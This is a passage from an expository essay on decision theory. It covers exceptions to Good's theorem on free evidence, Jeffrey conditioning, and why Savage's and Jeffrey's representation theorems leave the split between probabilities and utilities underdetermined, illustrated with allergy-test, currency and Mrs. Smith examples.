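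Evidence is free here only if getting it takes no money or time and means missing no opportunities. If waiting for the result lowered every patient's chance of recovery by one percentage point, the best policy's score would fall to 0.858, and the doctor should prescribe penicillin at once. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* reports the received wisdom that all the supposed exceptions to Good's theorem involve a hidden drawback of this kind. This plausibly explains an example in Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, in which a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography would rather not find out first who the villain is, because knowing would spoil the novel.

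Some other exceptions are harder to explain as costs. The proof assumes that observing something doesn't change it. Skyrms illustrates how this assumption can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is. The proof also assumes that people know they will condition correctly and then choose the best action. Someone who expects to panic at a positive result and act foolishly might be wise to refuse the test.

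Ahmed and Salow question the assumption that people can always tell exactly what they have learned. Their example is a clock with one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions. If the hand is at 53, you learn from a glance only that it is somewhere from 52 to 54. Before looking, you can buy either of two bets for 60 cents. One pays a dollar if the position is odd, the other if it is even. If you look, two of the three positions you can't rule out are even, so you buy the "even" bet and lose. Likewise, if the hand is at an even position, you buy the "odd" bet and lose. You know all this in advance, so you should refuse to look. Working out from "52 to 54" that the hand must be at 53 would require you to know precisely what your glance had taught you, and Ahmed and Salow deny that you do. They admit that philosophers disagree about this description of perception, but argue that a supposed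 platitude should not depend on it.

Schwarz's cases about prediction raise a different problem. A psychologist has predicted which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence favouring either, and has put a dollar in that one. Someone else offers you a note that names the box with the dollar and is 90% reliable. If you ignore the note, you are certain to get the dollar, whichever box you take. If you read it, you will follow its advice and get the dollar only 90% of the time. The proof fails here because it values each box separately, at 50 cents, and so undervalues choosing without looking. Skyrms points out that evidential decision theory can also recommend refusing free information when somebody has predicted the choice. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's result does not hold for people whose probabilities are imprecise.

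These cases show that looking first is not always rational, but they barely apply to the allergy test, because the result is easy to read, nobody set the patient's allergy based on a prediction about the doctor, and the doctor's knowledge affects recovery only through the choice of drug.

Good's theorem supports gathering new evidence, whereas Hosiasson's puzzle was also about using evidence we already have. Good replied that we can treat our existing evidence as a record, and consulting it as another observation. Schurz (2024), in *The Principle of Total Evidence*, builds on the same proof to argue that people should condition on everything they know. A doctor who ignores a known test result is in effect turning down free evidence.

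### When the evidence is uncertain

Conditioning requires a definite piece of evidence, which people do not always have. Suppose the doctor reads the test strip in poor light and comes away 80% confident that it is positive. No sentence may capture exactly what the doctor saw, so there is nothing suitable to condition on. Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for such cases, now known as Jeffrey conditioning. Divide the possibilities into a partition, a set of alternatives of which exactly one is true, such as "positive" and "negative". Then

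new P(h) = Σ old P(h | e) × new P(e)

where the sum runs over the alternatives e. The new chance of allergy is 0.8 × 32.1% + 0.2 × 0.6%, or about 25.8%. This is just above the threshold, so the second drug wins by 0.70 to 0.693. If the doctor were only 70% confident that the strip was positive, the chance of allergy would be about 22.7% and penicillin would be better. When the doctor is certain of the result, Jeffrey's rule gives the same answer as ordinary conditioning.

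The rule is correct only if the experience leaves the probabilities conditional on each alternative unchanged. Looking at the strip may change how likely the doctor thinks it is to be positive, but it must not change how likely an allergy would be if the strip were positive. Suppose that while squinting at the strip, the doctor notices that the kit is out of date, and knows that old kits give false alarms for 30% of patients without an allergy. A positive strip now means only a 13.6% chance of allergy. If the doctor is still 80% confident that the strip is positive, the correct chance of allergy is about 11%, and penicillin is clearly better. Using the old conditional probabilities would give a 25.8% chance and lead the doctor to choose the wrong drug.

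The doctor can avoid the mistake by using a finer partition, which classifies the possibilities by the kit's age as well as the strip's colour. But Skyrms notes that if there are finitely many possibilities, each with nonzero probability, every change of belief counts as Jeffrey conditioning on the finest partition. So the rule constrains people only once they have judged which partition the experience bears on. They must also judge how confident the experience should make them, since the 80% is an input to the formula. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey declined the name "Bayesian" in the sense of someone who always updates by conditioning, but accepted it in the sense of someone who maximises expected utility.

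Looking at the strip in poor light is still worthwhile if it takes no time, effort or money. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended Good's theorem to people who use Jeffrey's rule. Skyrms then showed that the theorem requires people to trust their future opinions in a specific sense, but requires no particular partition. Suppose the doctor thinks they might put the chance of allergy at 30% after looking. If they trust the process, the chance they now give to allergy, supposing they will end up at 30%, is also 30%. Their possible future estimates therefore average to their present one. The accurate test meets this requirement, since 14% of patients end up at 32.1% and 86% at 0.6%, which averages to 5%.

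The allergy example also shows why the theorem holds. As q rises from 0 to 25%, the expected utility of the best available drug falls in a straight line from 0.9 to 0.7, then stays at 0.7. Between any two points on this graph, the curve never lies above the straight line joining them. So if the doctor's estimate moves up or down from 5% but still averages 5%, the average expected utility of the best choice cannot fall below its present 0.86.

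Ulysses did not trust his future opinions in this way. He expected the Sirens' song to convince him that the rocks were safe, but he knew beforehand that this would not be evidence of their safety, so he had good reason to have himself tied to the mast. An update rule is a method for learning from evidence, so it does not cover changes in belief that a person expects a drug or such a song to cause.

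### Changes in the world, the evidence and the options

When people say advice changed because "the facts changed", they may mean that the world, the evidence or the options changed.

A change in the world alters the wise choice only if it changes somebody's evidence. A patient who tolerated penicillin in March may become allergic by June without showing any sign of it. The doctor should then still prescribe penicillin, even though it is now the worse drug. Knowing that allergies sometimes develop over time, the doctor has reason to raise q slightly for a patient whose last test was long ago, even if nobody has observed a change.

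Evidence can change when nothing else does. A patient who tests positive for an allergy may have had it since childhood, so only the doctor's information is new. Conditioning applies most directly to this kind of change.

The available options can change while the probabilities of the states stay the same. If the pharmacy runs out of penicillin, the doctor should prescribe the second drug, although penicillin would still score 0.86. If a new drug arrives that cures 88% of patients whether or not they are allergic, the doctor should prescribe that instead. The ranking of the older drugs stays the same in both cases. It could change if the new drug's arrival were itself evidence, for instance if the hospital had ordered it after a run of allergic reactions.

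Learning that an option exists fits the model less well. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Richard Bradley (2015) accepts the standard theory for people who know all their options and all the relevant possibilities, and can judge them precisely, but points out that people often don't meet these conditions. Schwarz's lecture notes, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, give the example of someone who walks along a highway because it hasn't occurred to them that they could go through the park. When it occurs to them, they may change their route without learning anything about the new route's likely weather or length. Possibilities that nobody had thought of are even harder to fit into the model, because they had no prior probability to revise.

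Some changes seem to alter the recovery rates themselves. Suppose that resistant bacteria spread through a region and penicillin now cures only 60% of non-allergic patients. The doctor can keep the rates fixed by including resistance in the description of the states, with a rate of 0.9 for a non-allergic patient with ordinary bacteria and 0.6 for one with resistant bacteria. News of the spread then raises the probability of the resistant states. This may resemble the freedom to redescribe that critics disliked in Stigler and Becker's theory of tastes, but it is less arbitrary because we could have asked the doctor before the news how well penicillin works against resistant bacteria. If the doctor would have said 60%, the rate was already among the doctor's beliefs. If the doctor had never considered resistance, we would be inventing the redescription after the event.

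### A choice known not to be the best

A 1991 example by the philosopher Frank Jackson, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, separates the wise choice from the choice that is in fact best. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it without completely curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely, and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot find out which is which.

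Jill should prescribe drug A, even though she knows that one of the other drugs would be better. The encyclopedia assigns a utility of 100 to a complete cure, 90 to partial relief and −100 to death. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected utility of 0, while drug A's is 90, assuming it is certain to give partial relief.

The example also shows that the option most likely to be best isn't always the one to choose. Suppose Jill finds weak evidence that B is the cure and puts the probability at 60%. B is now the drug most likely to be best, and A still has no chance of being best, but B's expected utility is only 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. With these utilities, Jill should switch to B only if she becomes more than 95% sure that it is the cure. She wants the same things for John throughout, but whether she should give him B depends on her evidence, even if B was the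 cure all along.

Not everyone accepts this verdict about what Jill ought to do. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, reports that Fred Feldman considered a case with the same structure and insisted that the right action is still the one that would in fact turn out best. Jackson replies that a theory of ethics needs "a story from the inside", something the person can use when deciding. Mason agrees with Jackson's conclusion but thinks that neither the example nor the appeal to usable guidance proves it. People use "right" in both ways. After a laboratory has identified the cure, Jill might naturally say that B would have been the right drug, while John says that she was right to play safe. Feldman's sense is useful for learning what to do next time, but Jackson's is the relevant one for choosing under uncertainty, because Jill cannot follow the instruction to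 prescribe the drug that is in fact the cure.

We still have to decide whether the wise choice depends on Jill's beliefs or on her evidence. If she misreads a journal and becomes convinced that B is safe, B maximises expected utility given her beliefs, but few people would call prescribing it wise. Mason proposes using the beliefs that a reasonable person would have in Jill's position. Conditioning helps in part, because it rules out reacting too much or too little to a result, but it does not guarantee reasonable starting beliefs. One doctor may put the chance of allergy at 5% and another at 1% before both see the same positive test. Even if both condition perfectly and want only the patient's recovery, they will prescribe different drugs.

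## The view that choices do not fix the split between values and beliefs

Two doctors who prescribe different drugs after the same test may have started with different beliefs, or they may value the outcomes differently. Someone who sees only the prescriptions cannot tell which. Ramsey and Savage seemed to have solved this problem in principle with representation theorems, which show how to work backwards from a person's preferences to that person's probabilities and utilities, provided the preferences obey certain axioms. Critics accept the mathematics but point out that many other pairs of probabilities and utilities lead to exactly the same choices. If so, a record of people's choices is not enough to show that a new fact changed their beliefs and left their values alone.

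### How to work backwards from preferences

Ramsey wanted to measure how strongly people believe things. He rejected the idea that strong beliefs come with strong feelings, because "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted", and proposed measuring how far people would act on a belief. But how people act also depends on what they want. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley 2004) reconstructs his method for separating beliefs from desires. The traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam can illustrate it.

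Ramsey begins with an event that the traveller thinks as likely as not and doesn't care about for its own sake, such as a coin landing heads. Suppose the traveller prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam but is indifferent between two bets, "Cardiff if heads, Amsterdam if tails" and "Amsterdam if heads, Cardiff if tails". They would choose the first bet if they thought heads more likely, and the second if they thought tails more likely. So they must give heads a probability of 1/2.

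The coin can then replace the lotteries that put Bangkok at 0.75 on a scale from Amsterdam at 0 to Cardiff at 1. If the traveller is indifferent between Dublin for certain and a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam, Dublin is worth 0.5. The traveller will then be indifferent between Bangkok and a toss between Cardiff and Dublin. Further tosses can divide the scale more finely.

Once he has the scale, Ramsey can measure other beliefs. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a ticket that sends them to Cardiff if the government loses the next election and to Amsterdam if it wins. If x is the probability they give to a defeat, then x × 1 + (1 − x) × 0 = 0.75, so x is 0.75. In general, if someone is indifferent between Z for certain and a ticket that gives X if E happens and Y if it doesn't, then

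P(E) = (U(Z) − U(Y)) / (U(X) − U(Y))

Like the method using lotteries, this one assumes that the traveller maximises expected utility, a theory Ramsey called only "a useful approximation to the truth". Bradley defends Ramsey by arguing that nobody can measure anything without some theory of what they are measuring. Using the election ticket also requires assuming that a trip to Cardiff is worth the same to the traveller whoever wins.

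Savage used the term "act" for an assignment of a prize to every state, such as £10 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. To find out which of two events someone thinks more likely, he offers the same prize on either. A person who would rather get £10 if it rains than £10 if it snows thinks rain more likely. Two of Savage's postulates keep this test consistent.

Savage's third postulate requires people to rank prizes the same way in every state that matters to their choices. Someone who prefers an umbrella to sunglasses must still prefer the umbrella even supposing that tomorrow is sunny. Most people would break this rule, and Savage proposed fixing this by describing the prizes more fully.

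The fourth postulate requires a person's bets to rank events in the same order of likelihood whatever the prize. Someone who would rather bet on rain than on snow for a £10 prize must also prefer to bet on rain when the prize is £1,000 or a bicycle.

Savage proved that anyone who obeys all his postulates chooses as if they were maximising expected utility with one particular set of probabilities and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero and unit. But the probabilities are unique only if we assume that each prize has the same utility in every state. Critics object to this assumption.

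### Different beliefs behind the same choices

Write f(s) for the prize that an act f gives in state s, and p(s) for the probability of that state. The act's expected utility is the sum of p(s) × U(f(s)) over all the states. Now take any other set of probabilities q in which no state has probability zero. Multiplying and dividing by q(s) changes nothing, so

Σ p(s) × U(f(s)) = Σ q(s) × [ (p(s) / q(s)) × U(f(s)) ]

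The bracket contains a new utility function, which depends on the state as well as the prize. Economists call this state-dependent utility. A person with beliefs q and the bracketed utilities scores every act the same way as a person with beliefs p and utilities U does, so the two always make the same choices.

The first doctor gives a patient a 5% chance of allergy and values recovery at 1 whether or not the patient is allergic. A second doctor thinks allergy is 50% likely, and assigns a utility of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 to the recovery of a patient without the allergy and 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 to the recovery of an allergic patient. With the same recovery rates as before, penicillin scores 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.86 for the second doctor, and the other drug scores 0.5 × 0.7 × 1.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.70. These match the first doctor's scores, so both prescribe penicillin, even though the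 second doctor thinks allergy is more likely and cares nineteen times as much about patients without it as about allergic patients.

Savage's postulates restrict only choices, and the two doctors make the same choices, so no stricter reading of the postulates could exclude the second doctor. Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, therefore calls the assumption that a prize has the same utility in every state a convention. This convention selects one set of probabilities from infinitely many, and no choice among Savage's acts could show that it is false.

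Baccelli (2021) concludes in *Expected Utility in 3D* that an economist could give everyone who obeys Savage's axioms the same beliefs, for example that all states are equally likely, and explain every difference in their choices by their values. Stigler and Becker did the reverse by giving everyone the same tastes.

Baccelli also points out that rescaling preserves more about values than about beliefs. Multiplying all the utilities in one state by the same positive number leaves their order and the relative sizes of the gaps unchanged. If someone's choices show that, if it rains, their first £10 matters twice as much to them as their second, this holds in every rescaled description. The values differ between descriptions only in how much £10 in the rain is worth compared with £10 in the sun, and an observer needs that comparison to work out the probability of rain.

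### Two currencies and one set of bets

In 1990, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane gave an example in which two sets of probabilities look equally natural. A dollar will buy 100, 125 or 150 yen, depending on which of three states occurs. Somebody who values small sums in proportion to their size is indifferent between three tickets, each of which pays one dollar in a different state.

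An American economist who assumes that a dollar is worth the same in every state will conclude that the person thinks the states equally likely, with probabilities (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A Japanese economist sees tickets that pay 100 yen in one state, 125 in another and 150 in the last. If a yen is worth the same in every state, a person who likes these tickets equally must think the smaller payments more likely. The probabilities then satisfy

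q₁ × 100 = q₂ × 125 = q₃ × 150

and since they add up to 1, they are (0.405, 0.324, 0.270).

Both economists have applied Savage's method correctly to the same preferences. Each gets a unique answer by assuming that one currency has the same value in every state. The Japanese economist assumes this of the yen, which makes a dollar worth 50% more in the last state than in the first. The American assumes it of the dollar, so the value of a yen varies instead.

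We could try to settle this by asking where the person shops. If they live in Osaka and local prices don't follow the exchange rate, yen are probably the better measure. But someone who buys rice from a neighbour and computers from California may have no currency whose value stays constant. In either case, we would be deciding from what we know of the person's life, not from the bets.

### A husband's bets on his wife's operation

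The best-known example comes from letters between the mathematician Robert Aumann and Savage, published in 1987. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) develops it in detail. In the example, Mrs. Smith is gravely ill and faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Her husband is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and she wants his opinion before she decides. She asks a decision theorist to find out what he believes by offering him bets.

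Mr. Smith maximises expected utility and has a definite opinion about his wife's operation, but money may have a different value to him if she dies. Baccelli assigns a prize of x dollars a utility of x if she lives, and considers four possibilities for its utility if she dies.

| Mr. Smith if his wife dies | Utility of x dollars | Chance of death he believes in | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
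| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | It depends on the stakes |
| Ascetic | −x | 1/3 | Death is less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | constant | 1/2 | 0 |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The cautious husband would give up his ambitions without his wife's support, so large sums would lose much of their appeal. He gives her death a probability of 1/2. He gives a probability of 1/10 to the event that she lives and a raffle ticket with a one-in-five chance wins. With a prize of $100, betting on her death scores 0.5 × √100 = 5 and betting on the raffle event scores 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he seems to think the raffle event more likely. With a prize of $9, the scores are 1.5 and 0.9, so he seems to think her death more likely. This reversal violates Savage's fourth postulate, but Baccelli denies that it makes Mr. Smith irrational. The postulate requires a person's attitude to risk to be the same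 in every state, and that requirement comes from the measuring technique rather than from good sense.

If his wife died, the ascetic husband would renounce the world and regard money as a burden. He would rather be promised a dollar if something impossible happens than a dollar if his wife dies, because he would never receive the first dollar. His ranking of prizes reverses depending on whether she lives, which violates the third postulate. In both of these cases, the decision theorist can at least tell that something has gone wrong.

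The other two husbands obey every postulate. Nothing would matter to the devastated husband if his wife died, so he puts no value on any prize he would receive then. He therefore bets like a man who is sure she will live. Savage's method gives her death a probability of zero, although the husband thinks she is as likely to die as to live.

The downhearted husband thinks his wife has a 50% chance of surviving. If she died, he would carry on but enjoy everything half as much. A $100 bet on her survival is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him, and the same bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. The decision theorist infers that he thinks survival twice as likely as death and reports a 67% chance of survival. If Mrs. Smith wants the operation only when her chance of survival is above 60%, she will agree to it because of this report, even though her husband's own estimate is below that.

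According to Baccelli, the only secure inference about beliefs is that a person who cares which prize they get in some event gives that event a probability above zero. Their bets don't show how far above zero it is, or which of two such events they think more likely. He adds that Ramsey's method does no better, because it either cannot express Mr. Smith's problem or is subject to it too.

### Jeffrey's theory and its extra freedom

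Savage's method fails when a prize changes its value from state to state. Jeffrey's theory does not separate prizes from states. A person ranks propositions by how much they would welcome the news that each is true, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved under what conditions such a ranking fits a probability function P and a desirability function V. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) illustrates the theory with the proposition "I have a refreshing swim with friends". Its desirability is the average of the desirabilities of swimming with cramp and swimming without cramp, weighted by their probabilities given the swim. Swimming with cramp divides further into drowning and not drowning. In Bolker's version, every proposition can be divided this way, so none is a final outcome whose value does not depend on belief.

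Bolker also worked out which other pairs of functions fit the same ranking. For any proposition A, they are

P′(A) = P(A) × (cV(A) + d)

V′(A) = (aV(A) + b) / (cV(A) + d)

The four constants must meet three conditions:

- ad − bc > 0, which ensures that a more desirable proposition stays more desirable.
- cV(T) + d = 1, where T is a proposition that is bound to be true. This makes the new probabilities of all the possibilities add up to 1.
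- cV(A) + d > 0 for every proposition A, which keeps every probability above zero.

The formula for P′ works because the product P(A) × V(A) adds up the way probability does. If two propositions cannot both be true, the product for "one or the other" is the sum of their separate products. Any weighted sum of P and this product therefore adds up the same way, and under the three conditions it is a probability function.

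A farmer gives a good harvest a probability of 0.4 and a desirability of 3, and a bad harvest a probability of 0.6 and a desirability of −2. The desirability of T is then 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0. If a = 1.75, b = 0, c = 0.25 and d = 1, the factor cV + d is 1.75 for the good harvest and 0.5 for the bad one.

| | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good harvest | 0.4 | 3 | 0.7 | 3 |
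| Bad harvest | 0.6 | −2 | 0.3 | −7 |

The new desirability of T is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7, which is still 0. If no proposition has an original desirability of −4 or lower, the two descriptions give every proposition the same rank, however finely we divide the harvests. Yet one describes a pessimist who expects a bad harvest, and the other describes an optimist who expects a good harvest but would mind a bad one far more.

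Any alternative set of beliefs that fits the farmer's preferences must involve a reversal like this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* explain, two probability functions that rank all the propositions in Bolker's framework in the same order must be the same function. The alternative must therefore rank at least two propositions differently by likelihood than the original does.

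Everyone accepts that the zero and unit of utility are conventional. In Jeffrey's theory, the constant c is a third convention, and choosing it also settles the probabilities. But the split between values and beliefs is only partly conventional, because the factor cV + d is the same for any two equally desirable propositions. If the farmer would welcome a good harvest and a daughter's engagement equally, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in every admissible description. Broome describes how to infer this from preferences. The test uses two equally desirable propositions and a third that is more or less desirable, no two of which can be true together. A person is indifferent between "the first or the third" and "the second or the third" only if the first two are equally probable.

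The range of desirabilities limits the freedom further. Suppose the best things the farmer can imagine have a desirability of 9 and the worst −9. Then, with b = 0 and d = 1, c must lie between −1/9 and 1/9, and the probability of a good harvest must lie between about 27% and 53%. If desirability has no upper or lower limit, c must be zero and the probabilities are unique. Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, notes that a person's preferences either fix a single probability function or allow a whole family of the kind above. Broome knows of no intuitive account of preferences without limits, so we cannot easily tell whether real people have them.

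Jeffrey's theory determines probabilities less precisely than Savage's seems to because it starts from fewer preferences. Savage asks people to rank every possible assignment of prizes to states, including "fine weather tomorrow if this coin lands heads". No coin can control the weather, so a person has to imagine a world that works differently from the real one. Jeffrey asks only about propositions as they stand, with the probabilities they already have. He regarded this as the main advantage of his theory, but it means giving up the artificial gambles from which Savage works out probabilities. Jeffrey accepts this loss in *The Logic of Decision*. A discussion of *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* mentions that one could make up for it by adding the person's direct judgments about which of two things is more likely.

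### Whether new evidence separates the descriptions

So far, the rival descriptions have fitted choices made at a single time. We might expect new evidence to distinguish them, because they start from different probabilities, which the same evidence will change by different amounts.

Thomas Kwa's post *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two billionaires, April and Autumn, who once gave their money to a malaria charity. Both thought that research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, had a 0.001% chance of working, and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. This made the research worth 100,000 lives on average, and they could save more by fighting malaria. Later both switch to alignment research. April now thinks it has a 10% chance of working. Autumn still thinks the chance is 0.001%, but she has come to care about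 distant future generations and now counts success as saving 100 trillion lives. Both now value the research at a billion lives on average, so they make the same donations, although April changed her beliefs and Autumn changed her values.

Kwa concludes that we cannot distinguish April from Autumn by their behaviour alone. This is true of their current donations, but a little evidence could lead them to choose differently. Suppose a new result is twice as likely if the research will work as if it won't. April's probability rises from 10% to about 18%, so she values the research at 1.82 billion lives. Autumn's very small probability almost exactly doubles, so she values it at 2 billion. If they could instead fund a project that was certain to save 1.9 billion lives, April would switch to it and Autumn would not.

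In the discussion of the post, Kwa considers a founder whose startup has a 10% chance of making $9 billion. The founder would feel more comfortable thinking of it as a 90% chance of making $1 billion, which has the same expected value. Then evidence arrives that favours success by 2 to 1. The true probability rises from 10% to 2/11, or about 18%, which raises the startup's expected value to $1.64 billion. If the founder instead updates the 90% figure, it rises only to about 95%, which gives an expected value of $0.95 billion. Reaching $1.64 billion with a $1 billion prize would require a 164% chance of success, which is impossible.

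That does not refute the claim that the descriptions are equivalent, because the founder has rescaled only the startup. The formula multiplies the utility of every option in every state by p/q. The true probabilities of success and failure are 0.1 and 0.9, and the comfortable ones are 0.9 and 0.1, so a dollar must count as 1/9 if the startup succeeds and as 9 if it fails. This applies to all the founder's money, including a guaranteed billion dollars. Before the evidence, the guaranteed billion scores 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 9 = 1. Afterwards, the comfortable probabilities are 18/19 and 1/19, and it scores 18/19 × 1/9 + 1/19 × 9 = 0.579.

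| Description | Startup before | Sure billion before | Startup after | Sure billion after | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance, ordinary dollars | 0.9 | 1 | 1.636 | 1 | 1.64 |
| 90% chance, only the startup rescaled | 0.9 | 1 | 0.947 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 90% chance, everything rescaled | 0.9 | 1 | 0.947 | 0.579 | 1.64 |

When everything is rescaled, the founder values the startup at 1.64 times the sure billion, as in the true description. Choices can distinguish April from Autumn for the same reason they can distinguish the founder's two descriptions. April and Autumn disagree about the value and the probability of success, but both place the same value on a certain rescue of 1.9 billion people, whether or not the research works.

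Karni proves the general result. Conditioning multiplies each state's probability by P(e | s) and divides by a constant, P(e). Before that division, each state contributes

q(s) × P(e | s) × (p(s) / q(s)) × U(f(s)) = p(s) × P(e | s) × U(f(s))

so q drops out again. The constants differ between the two descriptions, but within each description the same constant applies to every option and doesn't affect the ranking. We can check this with the two doctors. After a positive allergy test, the doctor who started at 50% thinks allergy is 90% likely. Penicillin scores 0.180 for this doctor and the other drug scores 0.196. The doctor who started at 5% gets 0.643 and 0.700. The ratio is 0.918 in both cases, and both doctors switch.

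This result is less damaging to the idea of fixed values than it first appears, because each doctor's utilities stay the same throughout and only the probabilities change. The two descriptions assign the doctor different beliefs and values, but in both, the test changes only the beliefs.

A critic can also hold the beliefs fixed and let the values change. Suppose the original doctor still thinks allergy is 5% likely after the positive test, but now values the recovery of an allergic patient at 6.43 and that of any other patient at 0.714. These values are the new probabilities divided by the old ones. Penicillin again scores 0.643 and the other drug 0.700. On this account, the doctor learned nothing but came to care nine times as much about allergic patients, relative to the others. The prescriptions before and after the test fit both this account and the one in which the doctor's beliefs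 changed.

### What actions can reveal

In all these examples, the person bets on states they cannot influence. If they can influence the states, the descriptions may imply different choices. Suppose the founder has sold the startup and holds a billion dollars for certain. A consultant offers to raise the startup's chance of success from 10% to 20% for free. If a dollar is worth the same to the founder in either state, the founder is indifferent to the offer. But in the fully rescaled description, the billion dollars has utility 1/9 if the startup succeeds and 9 if it fails. A founder with those values would refuse the offer and might well pay someone to sabotage the startup.

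An observer could still keep the rescaled description by supposing that the founder enjoys hiring consultants. In that description, the billion dollars scores 0.529 with the consultant and 1 without one, so multiplying the score of hiring by 1.89 makes the options equal again. Karni shows that new evidence can expose this kind of adjustment. If the founder now gets the same 2-to-1 evidence of success and the observer keeps the same multiplier, not hiring scores 0.579 and hiring scores 0.614. The rescaled description then implies that the founder would pay up to about $58 million for a consultant who can do nothing for someone with no stake in the company, while in the true description the founder would still pay nothing.

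By Karni's theorem, if actions affect the chances of events, and the possible evidence is varied enough, only one set of probabilities fits both a person's original preferences and their revised ones. The theorem assumes that evidence changes only the person's probabilities and leaves everything else fixed, including how much they like each action for its own sake. Because of this assumption, the method cannot test whether values stay fixed when new facts change choices.

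Insurance companies face a practical version of the problem. A policyholder can lower their risk of a heart attack by exercising, and how much they exercise depends on the policy's terms. In Karni (2008), *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, the insurer describes the policyholder's present preferences correctly but attributes them to the wrong beliefs and values. When new medical information arrives and the insurer revises the policy, it may mispredict the policyholder's new preferences and offer terms that they gladly accept but that no longer give them enough reason to exercise.

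A person's influence over events creates another difficulty. Baccelli borrows an example from the economist Jacques Drèze. Suppose we want to know how likely an archer thinks he is to hit a target. If we offer him $100 for missing, he can miss on purpose, so we learn nothing about his aim from his eagerness to take the bet. Baccelli treats this as a separate problem from Mr. Smith's. An archer might try his best to hit the target and still be such a bad loser that money would mean nothing to him after a miss. And many people whose beliefs we want to know, such as economic forecasters, have no influence over the events in question.

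### Prediction, advice and explanation

Some decision theorists reply that we can do without the split. To predict the doctor's prescriptions, we need only the product of probability and utility for each state and outcome. For a recovery without the allergy, the product is 0.95 in both descriptions (0.95 × 1 in one and 0.5 × 1.9 in the other). For a recovery with the allergy, it is 0.05 in both. We can score both drugs from these products and the recovery rates without saying which part of each product is belief.

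The products also predict what the doctor will do after a positive test. Multiplying each product by the chance of a positive result in that state gives each drug the same score it had in the doctor's advance plan, so the doctor switches.

Kwa notes that professional traders do something similar on purpose. They often price financial products as if losses were more likely than they are, because this gives the right prices for people who dislike losing money and makes the mathematics easier. The method works well as long as nobody mistakes the traders' probabilities for a forecast.

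Baccelli accepts that the products are enough for most prediction, but he points out that people often want to know someone's beliefs for another reason. Mrs. Smith needs to know how dangerous the operation is, not how her husband will bet. In a similar case he describes, a foreigner consults a local expert about an election. The expert believes that a certain candidate will win, but she loathes him so much that no winnings would console her if he did, so anyone who copied her bets would back the wrong side.

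Another hospital also could not learn how common the allergy is by watching our doctor prescribe, since the prescriptions are consistent with a rate of either 5% or 50%. People who take advice want the adviser's beliefs, to combine with their own values. The product of the adviser's beliefs and values is useless to them unless they share those values.

The split also matters for explaining a choice. Edward Elliott's *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that descriptions can lead to the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that the probabilities and utilities in Savage's theorem need not be the person's real beliefs and desires, but suggests that they are usually the best explanation of the person's preferences.

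This is a good answer to the critic who says that the allergy test changed the doctor's values. The critic has to suppose that a laboratory result made the doctor care exactly nine times as much about allergic patients, relative to the rest, and gives no reason for the number nine. A change in beliefs explains the number, because a positive result is nine times as likely in an allergic patient as in anyone else. A more accurate test would have a larger effect, and a test that the doctor knew to be faulty would have none. The critic can match each of these facts by adjusting the doctor's values again, but only by first working out what a change in belief would have done.

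The same reasoning doesn't always favour Savage's convention. The simplest account of the downhearted husband's bets is wrong. On that account, he thinks survival twice as likely as death and values money equally either way, but anyone who knew how much he loved his wife would doubt it. We trust the simple account of the doctor because we know of no reason why a doctor would care nineteen times as much about patients who don't have an allergy. Neither judgment comes from the choices themselves, so firmer evidence has to come from something other than ordinary bets, such as asking people directly what they believe.

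## The view that experience changes values as well as beliefs

Even if we could observe people's values and beliefs separately, we might find that their values change. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, describe a capitalist businessman who survives a plane crash and decides to devote his life to charity. Their other examples include a workaholic whose priorities change after an illness, and a racist who gives up racism after getting to know a neighbour of another race. All of these people probably learned something, but Dietrich and List doubt that this explains the whole change.

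A defender of fixed values can try to explain the businessman's switch to charity after the crash as a change in belief alone. Suppose he gives utility 10 to enjoying his wealth in old age, 0 to dying before he can, and 6 to a life of charity, however long it lasts. If he thinks he has a 90% chance of reaching old age, staying in business has an expected utility of 9, so he should stay. If the crash lowers his estimate to 50%, the expected utility of staying falls to 5 and he should switch to charity, although his utilities have not changed.

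This explanation works only if the crash lowered his estimate of his chance of reaching old age below 60%. A man who walked away unhurt has learned very little about how long he will live. If he still says that chance is 90%, this belief can't explain his change of mind. The defender can propose that some other belief changed, perhaps about how much pleasure money brings, but needs evidence for that too.

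### Considerations that start or stop mattering

Dietrich and List describe each alternative by its position on several dimensions. A wine may be red or white, sweet or dry, cheap or expensive, and more or less acidic. At any time, only some dimensions motivate a person, and Dietrich and List call these "motivationally salient". A drinker may know how acidic a wine is and not care. If acidity begins to matter to them, they may choose a different bottle without changing their mind about any fact.

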